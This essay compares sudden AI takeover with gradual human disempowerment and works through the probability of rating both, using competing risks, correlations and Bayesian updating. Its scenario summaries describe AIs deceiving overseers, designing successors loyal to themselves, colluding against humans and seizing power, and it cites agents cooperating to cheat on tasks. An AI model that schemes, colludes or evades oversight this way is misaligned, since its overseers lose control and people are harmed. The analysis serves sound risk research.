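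### Wouldn't AI advisers warn people?

Suppose that alignment succeeds, meaning that each AI faithfully serves its user. People could then ask their AIs what is likely to happen. A board member about to vote to hand a company over to AI could ask whether the board will still be in charge in five years, and vote against the plan if the answer is no. People wouldn't need to coordinate, because wanting to keep their own power is reason enough to ask.

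Sceptics add that keeping control should put owners at little competitive disadvantage, because an AI that serves its owner can compete as hard as one that serves nobody and still let the owner decide how to use what it gains. Christiano has called a version of this idea strategy-stealing, meaning that an aligned AI could do on someone's behalf whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence.

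Defenders of the gradual-loss argument illustrate it with a simple model in which two teams of people and AIs compete. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives its AI the same instruction but adds that the team's people must stay in charge. The defenders expect the first team to win, and they expect that no human will be running it by then.

Whether they are right depends largely on whether keeping control uses up resources once or slows growth every year. Suppose the teams start equal and each grows by 50% a year. If staying in charge uses up 10% of the second team's resources once, that team has 47% of the combined total from then on. If staying in charge slows its growth to 40% a year, its share falls to 33% after ten years and 11% after thirty. Sceptics expect a one-time loss, since a reliably aligned AI can check its own successors, while defenders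 expect the loss to recur, because each new generation of AI needs expensive checks and the people who skip them get ahead.

Advice also helps only if the adviser works for the person asking, and many AIs will work for institutions. If a government's AI serves the state itself, the officials who nominally direct it may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country is well on the way to dictatorship. A law-abiding adviser might even tell a citizen that the political system needs drastic reform but decline to help bring it about.

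Even perfect advice may not solve a problem that takes many people to fix. A group of monkeys, for example, might live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some have devoted human lawyers who can see what is coming. But companies keep bidding for the land and the government keeps taxing it, until even the monkeys with investments have to sell and then go broke paying rent. Defenders think it is an open question whether groups coordinate better when all their members become smarter at once. Smarter diplomats might end an arms race, or they might only get better at making threats.

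*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical essay, questions whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be bad, since humans are selfish and often incompetent. It rates such outcomes as about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that people may be able to deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas with a takeover or a coup, it may be too late by the time anyone can see the danger.

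Mowshowitz partly agrees, and thinks that asking an aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment "could work". But he worries that people will take irreversible steps before they ask, for example by making extremely capable models available to everyone. The objection about advisers seems strong for people who already have power, such as large shareholders and heads of government, because they can act on the advice, but it is much weaker for everyone else. If alignment works, most people losing control while a few keep it looks more likely than everyone losing it.

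### Would people resist?

Jedlička objects instead that gradual accounts treat people as onlookers, with feedback loops that make matters worse but none that hold the process back. English textile workers, the Luddites, resisted mechanisation by smashing power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over its use. The workers threatened today are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

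Jedlička expects societies to split between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it. The two groups might come into conflict before the most powerful systems exist. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. The loss of influence could also differ between countries, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and China's Communist Party can tightly control how companies use AI.

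Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but, as Jedlička reads them, assume that security forces equipped with AI would suppress it. The historical cases give them some support. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the power looms stayed in use. Strikes work by withholding labour, so resistance is most powerful early on, when the harm is still mild and many people enjoy what AI does for them, and weakest later, when people would have most reason to resist. National differences may not last either, if cautious countries fall so far behind that they have to give up their caution or depend on others for defence.

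Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades or permanently. His critique makes a smooth slide into disempowerment look unlikely, but a turbulent one could still leave humans disempowered.

### Many small harms and then a shock

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave a different account of gradual risk from AI in 2025, which Jedlička also criticises. In Jedlička's summary, AI causes many harms that society could survive one at a time. AI assistants manipulate people, hackers and makers of biological weapons get better tools, surveillance spreads, trust declines, economies become unstable, and governments and companies violate people's rights. Each harm leaves society less able to absorb the next. Because the change is gradual, people fail to react in time,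 and the harms eventually converge and trigger an irreversible collapse.

In Kasirzadeh's account, institutions break, whereas in that of Kulveit and colleagues, they may work better than ever but stop serving people. A booming economy and a stable government would reassure someone worried about Kasirzadeh's scenario, yet they are compatible with an advanced stage of the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Kasirzadeh's scenario also ends abruptly, and AI could cause most of the harms in it without replacing any workers.

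Chin treats two kinds of gradual loss of control as one risk. He defines gradual loss of control as small disruptions that build up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But in the pathway he describes, AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live, which requires no such event. The distinction matters because backup systems and better emergency planning would help against a shock but would do little for citizens whose government no longer needs them.

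### What the job figures can show

The first step in the argument, AI replacing human labour, is the easiest to check, but job figures alone cannot confirm it. Unemployment can rise because of a recession, and a company that cuts staff may blame AI rather than admit a mistake. Layoff figures can also understate the effect, because they leave out jobs that companies give to AI instead of hiring someone.

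Jedlička points out that what the public believes caused a layoff matters more politically than the true cause. He thinks current protests against AI are too small to halt its spread, though they could grow if people are angry about surveillance and censorship as well as job losses.

Job figures don't measure control either. People can lose a kind of work without losing influence, as happened when most of the population of rich countries left farming. A programmer could keep their job but lose influence if they moved from writing code to reviewing what an AI has written, and the reviews became a formality. Employment statistics would not show that change.

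Better measures of human control would be how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation, what share of tax revenue comes from wages, and whether laws still follow public opinion when large companies want something else. No government yet raises most of its money from AI companies, so the claim that governments would stop responding to people once the economy no longer needs them rests on theory and on imperfect comparisons with oil states.

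### Time, rivals and a way to stop

The scenario takes time because companies have to reorganise around AI, governments have to change where their money comes from, and armies have to replace soldiers. The writer Benjamin Todd, in a summary that Mowshowitz cites, suggested that the whole process could take perhaps five to ten years. Mowshowitz thinks people might lose the ability to recover sooner than that. If one AI took control of the world within months, these changes would not have got very far.

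This erosion of control also needs several competing actors. The freight company in the earlier example stopped requiring its manager's approval because a rival had. A company or government without serious rivals could choose to keep people in charge even if that were expensive. Competition between countries is probably harder to deal with than competition between companies, because a government can make rules for every company in its territory but not for those abroad.

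The process also requires that no government, group of governments or mass movement can halt it. Mowshowitz expects this condition to hold. He argues that stopping people from using AI would be much harder than stopping companies from developing it, and the world hasn't managed even that. He may be too pessimistic, since AI would still depend on chip factories and data centres that governments can control. A few governments acting together could restrict which AI systems are allowed to run, but they would have to do it before they came to depend on the revenue.

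## Can both scenarios happen in the same world?

One argument for treating the two scenarios as rivals is that a sudden takeover would cut the gradual one short. Todd estimates that gradual disempowerment would take five to ten years. If one AI took over within months, institutions would have barely begun to erode, and people would have no control left to lose afterwards.

Competition is another reason to think that each scenario would prevent the other. Gradual disempowerment depends on competition, and neither an AI that rules the world nor a world government has rivals. Conversely, if many AI systems stay roughly equal for decades, none ever gains a decisive strategic advantage, and the sudden takeover never happens.

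Only some of these premises contradict each other.

| Sudden takeover needs | Gradual disempowerment needs | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI that can at some point defeat all opposition | Several AIs or organisations that compete | Only if the competitors stay roughly equal forever |
| A seizure that ends human control | No seizure | Yes, as accounts of how humanity finally lost control |
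| Months | Years | No, if the years come first |
| An AI with goals its makers did not intend | AIs that may obey their owners perfectly | No, because different AIs can have different goals |
| A leader that keeps its best methods secret | Cheap AI that everyone uses | They pull apart, but a company can sell its older models and keep the newest |

Humanity can lose its final say only once, so the probabilities of losing it to a seizure and of losing it without one cannot add up to more than 100%. Most of the two scenarios' other premises are in tension but can both be true, so evidence for one scenario makes the other less likely without ruling it out. For example, if followers keep catching up with the leading AI company within weeks, a single winner becomes less likely and institutions have longer to erode. But a single winner could still emerge, because competition can last for years and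 then end.

### A slow race with one winner

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay on soft takeoff tried to show how that could happen. He assumed that AI would transform the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country with a thirty-year technological lead could probably have conquered everyone else. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had steamships with iron hulls. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between four months and three years, and technology companies often have leads like that. A company that kept its discoveries secret could also use everything its rivals published, so Kokotajlo expected its lead to last.

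He later withdrew this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

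For example, suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 100 that nobody else knows, which puts the leader about a year ahead. Then the whole field speeds up tenfold, mostly through public research, while the leader's stock of secrets stays the same. Its rivals can now produce 100 ideas in about five weeks, so the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the 20th century.

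The correction makes a single winner less likely when progress is slow and widely shared, which supports the case for rivalry, but it does not rule one out. Kokotajlo still thinks a lead of a few months to a few years would probably be decisive, if anyone could keep it. He also thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain such a lead. According to his review, Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. A government might pull ahead by taxing the whole AI economy and spending the money on one secret project.

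If a slow race ends with one winner, both scenarios have probably happened to some degree. Companies and governments will have used AI widely for years, so people will have lost influence before the winner appears. Competition drives both stages. It pushes firms to replace their staff, and to spend heavily on research and keep the results to themselves, until perhaps one of them has no competitors left. If people somehow kept firm control of their institutions during the race, only the takeover would have happened, after long preparation.

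### Weakened defences and then a takeover

Kokotajlo and Christiano may have been talking past each other about companies. Kokotajlo had in mind a company that is taken over by its own AIs and then takes over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", not one that goes to war with it. Such a takeover would be much easier in a country where officials already rely on AI for most of their decisions.

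A hypothetical country has spent six years putting AI in charge of its banks, power grid and air defences. The engineers who could run the grid by hand have retired. Ministers nominally approve the AI's decisions but haven't rejected one for two years. Today, a misaligned AI would first have to get control of enough computers, weapons or people to resist a shutdown. In the hypothetical country, its owners have already given it much of that control, and people would be slow to notice that something had gone wrong. It could therefore take over with a much smaller lead than it would need now.

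A harmful but limited accident along the way might frighten people into taking back control of the grid. But a string of accidents could leave a country less able to protect itself. If AI advisers had misled politicians and a surveillance system had collapsed, the public would trust governments less, and governments would be less able to act together, when they needed both that trust and that ability.

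This path includes both scenarios, one after the other. Economic competition causes the erosion of human control, while the takeover comes from the AI pursuing its own goals. Christiano's "bang" roughly follows this path, except that many systems fail or defect together. Kokotajlo wrote in his review that he had come to see some version of it as the most plausible disaster.

The effect of a sudden takeover depends on how much control people have already lost. If people can still overrule their AI systems when one AI seizes power, the seizure ends human control. If AI-run companies and ministries stopped responding to people ten years earlier, human control has already ended gradually. The takeover then changes only which AI is in charge, although humanity might not survive it.

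### AIs that join forces

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a takeover and a displacement of people happen at the same time. A committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against them. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. About 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory bank and act almost as a single mind.

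The company deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-5 becomes indispensable rather than attempting an open coup, since people might still manage to switch it off. It gives senior officials, members of Congress and military leaders better advice than any human could, trades favours between them, and keeps alarming evidence from the committee. December is probably the last month in which people have any real chance of keeping control.

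Most of what looks like gradual disempowerment comes after that. In 2028 people lose their jobs, but the government handles the transition so well that they are happy to be replaced. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, makes the same argument in Beijing, so both countries take humans out of the loop. The two AIs have different goals but have agreed to support each other against people. In 2029 they arrange a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It serves the goals of the two AIs, though the governments believe it will serve both nations. Leaders and managers keep doing their jobs, but only as a formality. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

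The argument from time looks weaker after this story. Agent-5 doesn't have to wait for society to reorganise, because it only needs to win over a fairly small number of powerful people. Institutions can fail from the top within weeks and still keep running for years afterwards. An ordinary citizen in 2028 would see lost jobs, generous payments and politicians who take a lot of advice from AI, and could reasonably conclude that the gradual scenario was under way and going rather well.

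This scenario is a sudden takeover in its speed and intent. It begins with one AI capturing one government, involves two AIs for a while and ends with one. It also overlaps with gradual disempowerment, because the race between the United States and China puts real pressure on both to automate their armies and factories, and the AIs use that pressure for their own purposes.

The alliance is probably the most disputed step. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, argues that it is implausible because the two AIs are so unequal in power and would have trouble negotiating. The inequality is large. By mid-2028 the Agent-5 copies have gone through the equivalent of a century in six months, while DeepCent-2 was only mildly superhuman at the start of the year. Agent-5 might do better to wait until it could win without a deal. But even a much weaker AI can make a war very destructive if it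 has a nuclear power's army behind it, and Agent-5 may prefer to make concessions to avoid one.

The AIs replace their chips in stages, and each stage makes betrayal more dangerous, so neither AI has to rely on the other's good will. For example, if one side breaks the deal when 30% of its chips already run Consensus-1, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. This assumes that the AIs know how to build a successor that reliably does what they designed it to do, which people do not currently know how to do.

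### Does it matter how many AIs there are?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect superhuman AIs to reach an arrangement with one another that excludes people, whether there are two AIs or twenty. If the researchers are right, a multipolar world offers people no protection, and whether there is one AI or many matters little to human survival.

Because fighting is wasteful, two AIs can both gain by cooperating even if they want the world's resources for different purposes. Suppose that while they oppose each other, people can play one off against the other, and each AI expects to get 5% of what it wants. If they work together, they have an 80% chance of ending human control and splitting everything evenly, so each expects 40%. Both should take the deal, though each would rather have everything. They would refuse only in unusual cases, such as when one wants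 as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as few as possible.

Critics answer that two AIs which both want the whole universe are enemies in the long run, so either might just as well ally with people against the other. MIRI's side replies that people would make poor allies. A superhuman AI might be able to predict whether another AI will keep a bargain. People can't, so an AI has little reason to make its cooperation depend on theirs. If people could tell which AIs would keep their promises, they could just build one of those and wouldn't need to play several against each other.

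MIRI is no more hopeful about a single developer. MIRI (2025) considered a scenario where one project develops advanced AI under tight international controls and all others are banned, and judged that by far the most likely result is that everyone dies. In its view, the danger comes from building superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align, and neither competition nor a monopoly would fix that.

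The strongest reply is that some of the AIs might be aligned. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, the one with several American companies, an aligned model called Elara-3 bargains with the misaligned Agent-4 and Deep-2. Those two see only a 10% chance of a successful takeover and expect Elara-3 to overtake them if they wait, so they settle for three quarters of space. Earth and the last quarter go to Elara-3, which acts for the United States and its allies. Humanity loses most of its potential but survives. In the race ending, the AIs also make a deal, but none of them is aligned, and everyone dies.

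The number of AIs could matter because it affects the chance that at least one is aligned. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer independently has a 20% chance of aligning its AI.

| | One developer | Three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Every leading AI is aligned | 20% | 1% |
| Some are aligned and some are not | – | 48% |
| None is aligned | 80% | 51% |

Having three developers makes complete failure less likely, but it also makes complete success very unlikely. Most of the probability taken from these two outcomes goes to the mixed one, which is only as good as the bargain the aligned AIs can get, and bargaining could fail. The assumption that developers fail independently is also optimistic. Cotra expects them to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so a bad method may fail for all of them at once. She thinks misaligned AIs running the American and Chinese militaries might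 cooperate against both governments even if they had different goals.

Another reply is that MIRI's argument applies to AIs far beyond human ability, and people might keep weaker ones from coordinating. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* gives an example. Researchers take copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. The copies all choose the simplest lie, that the work is too complicated for people to understand. But they can't communicate to agree on the details, so their answers to follow-up questions contradict one another, and the researchers catch them. People could use divided AIs like these to strengthen their defences before anything smarter existed.

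MIRI's researchers think that this only postpones the problem, because someone would have to get enough protection out of the weaker AIs to stop a stronger one that might arrive six months later. Some evidence also suggests that keeping AIs apart is hard in practice. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI worked together in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This suggests that agents from one developer can coordinate against its wishes well before they are superhuman.

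MIRI's conclusion seems right if all the AIs are misaligned and far more capable than people. It is too strong as a general rule because it assumes that every AI is misaligned, and a world with one aligned AI among several would look very different.

### A single power that lets AI decide

Gradual disempowerment could also happen after competition has ended, with people in charge. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, also by the AI Futures Project, comes close to describing this. The committee shuts down Agent-4, and OpenBrain goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. The President forces the trailing American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI chips from 20% to 50%. Ten to twenty executives and officials now control the AIs, and each can read the others' conversations with the models. The later models appear to be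 aligned, and within a few years most of the world belongs to a federal government that the United States effectively controls.

No AI has taken power by force from anyone in that government, but by February 2028 OpenBrain's chief executive consults Safer-3, one of the new models, on most decisions. In June, American and Chinese diplomats handle the formalities while their AIs steer the negotiations. The researchers responsible for checking whether the next model is aligned depend on tests written mostly by AIs. Later, some citizens propose asking the AI what kind of society people should want. Others object that it could talk humanity into anything, so the AI would in effect be choosing.

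Competitive pressure explains only part of this. Early on, the race with China rushes everyone, but people keep following the AI's advice after the race ends. The advice is better than what people come up with, and checking it seems like wasted effort when it is nearly always right. So competition speeds up the loss of control but may not be necessary for it. A power without rivals has time for slow human checks, if it still wants them.

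This counts as gradual disempowerment if the people in charge can no longer overrule the AI or wouldn't know when to. Humans have then lost control gradually in a world with a single power. Otherwise, a few humans still hold power and everyone else has lost it. That is power concentration, which is neither of the two scenarios.

The slowdown ending leaves open whether the committee returns its power to democratic institutions or uses the AIs to keep it, probably forever. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) sums up the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which is a little too gloomy about the second. It also describes the same team's later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Even in that much slower world,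 just 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan is meant to keep the changes reversible and spread power widely, but people would still have to decide how much to leave to the AI, even without pressure from a rival.

### Which forms exclude each other?

Two pairs of claims are mutually exclusive. If AI systems or their owners stay roughly equal in power forever, no single AI ever takes over. And if people lose their final say without a seizure, a later seizure can't have caused that loss.

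The two scenarios are more plausible in the same world if one follows the other. Years of gradual loss of control can make a takeover easier, and a slow race can produce a winner. Gradual loss can follow a takeover only if the winner answers to people, as the committee's AIs do, because a hostile AI that had taken over would leave people no control to lose.

The scenarios overlap when AIs seize power through institutions that are already handing it to them, as in the race ending. They could also happen in different countries. One country might gradually hand its economy and army to AI over ten years while another kept people in charge of both. An AI that gained control of the first country could then attack the second, which would suddenly lose control to the same AI.

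## What does probability theory demand of someone who rates both high?

A forecaster can consistently rate both scenarios high. If each scenario means the way humanity finally loses control, at most one can happen, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. A forecaster could give 40% to sudden takeover and 40% to gradual disempowerment, leaving only 20% for everything else, including power concentration and a future that goes well. Giving 60% to each would be inconsistent.

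The second forecaster could reply that they use looser definitions, under which both scenarios can happen in the same world. But then they must give at least a 20% chance to both happening, since 60% and 60% add up to 120%.

How someone divides their probability of doom between acute and gradual disempowerment depends on how they define the two. In an August 2025 interview, Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, to make this division. Duvenaud gave only a total, 70–80% by 2100. Shortly before, he had said that in the most likely future, people go some way down the gradual path and then fail at alignment or suffer a much faster takeover. He would have to classify that future before he could divide the total. If he treated the two kinds as exclusive and split 75% evenly, each would get 37.5%.

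People break the sum rule easily. Riege, Sulutvedt and Teigen (2014), in *Format dependent probabilities*, describe a Norwegian television programme that asked four musicians and disc jockeys to estimate each of 20 songs' chances of winning the 2009 Eurovision Song Contest. Each person's estimates added up to between 295% and 975%, apparently because they judged each song on its own merits. The mistake is rarer when there are only two possible outcomes, but a question about the future of AI has several. In an experiment with 30 students, those who came up with their own numbers made them add up to 100% in 53% of cases, compared with 15% for those who picked numbers from a scale. A survey that gives each AI risk its own slider therefore probably makes the error more likely.

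Two exclusive events are also negatively correlated. Imagine all the ways the future could go, and score each event 1 where it happens and 0 where it doesn't. If the events have probabilities p and q, their covariance is the chance that both happen, which is zero, minus pq. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)), gives the correlation:

−√(pq / ((1−p)(1−q)))

If the two scenarios exclude each other and each has a 30% probability, the correlation between them is −0.43. At 5% each it is only −0.05, so the exclusion hardly matters to someone who thinks both scenarios are unlikely. At 50% each it is −1, because exactly one of them must happen.

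This correlation gives no reason to lower either estimate, but it means ruling out one scenario should raise the estimate for the other. A forecaster who gives each scenario 30%, then learns only that no takeover will happen, should raise the estimate for gradual disempowerment to 30/70, or 43%.

### Whichever catastrophe comes first

Whichever AI scenario comes first rules out the other, just as a patient who dies of heart failure cannot later die of cancer. This causes difficulty when people estimate each risk, as they naturally do, by imagining that nothing else goes wrong. Statisticians who study patients with several illnesses call this problem "competing risks".

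Suppose that each scenario has a constant hazard of 3% a year, the rate at which it ends human control while people still have it. Over 25 years, either scenario alone would have a probability of 1 − e^(−0.03 × 25), or 53%. When both are possible, the combined hazard is 6% a year and the total probability is 1 − e^(−0.06 × 25), or 78%. The hazards are equal, so each scenario accounts for half of that, 39%. Adding the stand-alone figures would give an impossible 106%.

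With unequal constant hazards, each scenario gets a part of the total in proportion to its hazard.

| Yearly hazard of takeover | Yearly hazard of gradual loss | Takeover within 25 years | Gradual loss within 25 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 53% | 0 | 53% |
| 3% | 3% | 39% | 39% | 78% |
| 1.5% | 3% | 23% | 45% | 68% |

In the bottom row, gradual loss has become more likely although its hazard hasn't changed. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) shows the same effect in an imaginary drug trial. The drug halves the death rate from one disease and doesn't change the death rate from other causes, yet more patients eventually die of the other causes because more of them live long enough to do so.

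A forecaster who gives 53% to each scenario may therefore have correctly answered a different question, which is how likely each scenario would be if the other were impossible. But that likelihood depends on what made the other impossible. Koller and colleagues mention the case of a world without deaths from lung cancer. If a new chemotherapy had prevented those deaths, other death rates would stay about the same, but if people had stopped smoking, fewer would die of heart disease too. Similarly, a method that reliably aligned every AI would prevent hostile takeovers and leave economic competition in place, whereas a worldwide halt to advanced AI would reduce both risks.

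The 53% figure assumes that removing one hazard would leave the other unchanged. Koller and colleagues point out that data on causes of death cannot test this assumption. Hinchliffe and Lambert (2013), in *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, add that even when it holds, stand-alone figures are of little use to patients, who have to make decisions while also at risk of dying from other causes. Medical researchers still get this wrong fairly often. Koller and colleagues found problems with competing risks in 35 of the 50 studies they reviewed from leading journals. It would be surprising if AI forecasters, who have no such deaths to study, did much better.

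The deadline can also change the answer considerably. Suppose takeover has a hazard of 4% a year for the next ten years and 1% after that, while gradual loss starts at 1% and rises to 5% once institutions depend on AI. Within ten years, takeover has a probability of 31% and gradual loss 8%. Within 25 years, the figures are 37% and 38%. Two people with these same beliefs could seem to disagree sharply if one was asked about 2036 and the other about 2051.

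### Correlation across worlds and across forecasters

Consider one forecaster who gives 10% to each scenario and another who gives 40% to each. Both believe that the scenarios exclude each other. Across the possible worlds each of them imagines, the correlation is −0.11 for the first forecaster and −0.67 for the second. But across the two forecasters, the correlation between their estimates is +1, since whoever is more worried about takeover is also more worried about gradual disempowerment. (With only two people who differ on both questions, it has to be +1 or −1. It would still be +1 with a hundred people, if they disagreed about the total and all split it evenly.)

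Such a pattern is likely because the scenarios share premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents a probability tree in which two branches lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In both, transformative AI arrives and then takes over, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, so the probability of each branch includes p₁p₂. A reader who doubts that transformative AI will arrive has to lower the probability of both branches. Gradual disempowerment requires very capable AI and people failing to stop what is happening, but it doesn't require the takeover.

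People also disagree widely about the total. According to *We made a map of the doom debate*, which introduces an online tool for entering one's own probabilities in such a tree, the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance of extinction below 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it above 99.99%. When two people are that far apart, the one with the higher total will probably also give higher probabilities for most kinds of catastrophe.

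Biologists have met this problem in animals. Food that an animal uses for growth is not available for producing young, yet the animals that grow most may also have the most young, because some find far more food than others. In 1986, Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong worked out when this happens. In *Detecting context-dependence in the expression of life history tradeoffs*, Bliard, Martin and colleagues call it an ecological version of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within individuals can disappear or reverse in comparisons between individuals. Beckerman, de Roij and colleagues state the condition in *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* (2013): the trade-off shows up across a population only if animals vary more in how they divide their resources than in how much they acquire.

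For forecasters, the counterpart of food is D, the total probability a person gives to losing control in either way. Let s be the share of D that the person gives to sudden takeover, so that takeover has probability sD and gradual disempowerment has probability (1−s)D. Assume that s averages 1/2 and is independent of D, so that pessimists are as likely as optimists to favour either scenario.

The covariance of the two estimates is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

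1. The average of the product is E[s(1−s)] × E[D²]. Since E[s²] = Var(s) + 1/4, this equals (1/4 − Var(s)) × E[D²].
2. Each estimate averages E[D]/2, so the product of the averages is E[D]²/4.
3. Subtracting, and using Var(D) = E[D²] − E[D]², gives **Cov = Var(D)/4 − Var(s)·E[D²]**.

Disagreement about the total increases Var(D) and makes the two estimates rise and fall together, while disagreement about which scenario is likelier increases Var(s) and makes one estimate rise as the other falls. The covariance is positive when people disagree enough about how likely a catastrophe is, relative to their disagreement about which kind it would be. If the shares have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for example, the covariance is positive only when the standard deviation of D is more than about 44% of its average.

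The following table shows eight invented forecasters. Each cell gives a person's probability of sudden takeover and then of gradual disempowerment.

| Share given to takeover | Total of 20% | Total of 80% | Total of 40% | Total of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6%, 14% | 24%, 56% | 12%, 28% | 18%, 42% |
| 70% | 14%, 6% | 56%, 24% | 28%, 12% | 42%, 18% |

Among the four people whose totals are 20% or 80%, the correlation between the two estimates is +0.25. Among the four whose totals are 40% or 60%, it is −0.61. Both groups disagree equally about how to divide the total between the two scenarios, and everyone's estimates obey the rules of probability. So a positive correlation in a survey doesn't show that respondents have contradicted themselves or that the scenarios are compatible.

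The assumption that s is independent of D could easily fail. Bliard and colleagues warn of the same problem in animals that divide food differently depending on how much they get. Suppose an optimist gives 4% to takeover and 16% to gradual disempowerment, while a pessimist gives 64% and 16%. They disagree only about takeover, so the covariance is zero. People who are very pessimistic because they expect a misaligned superintelligence could well follow roughly this pattern.

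### What should still trade off

Shares of the total risk have to trade off even when the probabilities don't. Hinchliffe and Lambert calculate such shares for causes of death by dividing the probability of dying from each cause by the total probability of death. For AI, the same calculation gives the probability of each scenario on the assumption that one of them happens. The forecasters at 10% and 10% and at 40% and 40% both get shares of 50% and 50%, so they agree on how likely each kind is if a catastrophe happens. If a survey counts only two kinds, every point added to one share comes off the other, so the correlation between the shares across forecasters is −1 whatever their totals, unless everyone gives the same shares and the correlation is undefined. With a third kind, such as power concentration, the two shares are less tightly linked, because both can rise if the third falls.

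Duvenaud said in an interview that if he regarded a future of flourishing competition among machines as good, his probability of doom would fall to 5–10%. That is roughly his chance of a stable single power that gets values mostly wrong, and about a tenth of his total. It is the only number in the interview that comes close to showing how he divides his total between the two risks, but it doesn't separate sudden from gradual because it concerns the number of powers, not the speed.

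Evidence that bears only on takeoff speed should also move the two estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each scenario and 40% to neither, then sees a sign that takeoff will be fast. They think this sign had a 60% chance of appearing if a sudden takeover is coming, 20% if gradual disempowerment is coming, and 40% if neither is. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, then rescales the results to total 100%.

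| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| If the sign appears | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| If it doesn't | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The sign has a 40% chance of appearing, and the top row is the average of the two lower rows, weighted by 40% and 60%. A careless forecaster might take the 45% chance of takeover in a fast takeoff and the 40% chance of gradual disempowerment in a slow one, and report both as overall probabilities. These would add up to 85%, when the total they actually believe is 60%.

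Real evidence is rarely this clean. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled suggests a faster takeoff, but it also makes very capable AI more likely to arrive at all. If such a finding had an 80% chance of appearing before a takeover, 50% before gradual disempowerment and 30% otherwise, the forecaster should move to 47% for takeover, 29% for gradual disempowerment and 24% for neither. The estimate for gradual disempowerment hardly changes. Other news could raise both estimates, but the ratio between them must always be multiplied by how much more likely the evidence was before one outcome than before the other, which in this example is 80/50, or 1.6.

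People also need to agree on what "slow" and "fast" mean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines a slow takeoff as continuous progress that outsiders can observe, even if it is faster than exponential, and a fast one as a jump in capability that outpaces outside observation. A smooth climb to superhuman AI in six months would be slow by that definition but fast in calendar time, so two forecasters who agree about AI could still draw opposite conclusions from it.

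### A test for stated probabilities

A reader who comes across a set of probabilities, or has written one down, can check it like this:

1. Fix one deadline and one definition of each outcome. Put any path that mixes the scenarios in a single category.
2. Ask whether each number allows for another catastrophe happening first. If not, multiply together the chances of avoiding each risk to get the chance of avoiding them all. Subtract that from 100% to get the total risk, and divide the total among the risks in proportion to their hazards. This assumes that the risks are independent and that their hazards stay in the same proportion over time.
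3. Add up all the outcomes, including the one where nothing goes wrong. They should come to 100%.
4. Divide each catastrophe by the total risk, and ask whether the resulting shares look right on their own.
5. Imagine learning only that the takeoff will be fast, and then only that it will be slow. The shares should move in opposite directions, and the new probabilities, weighted by how likely each piece of news is, should average out to the current ones.

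The test detects inconsistency, not error. Someone who gives both scenarios 1% can pass it as easily as someone who gives both 40%.

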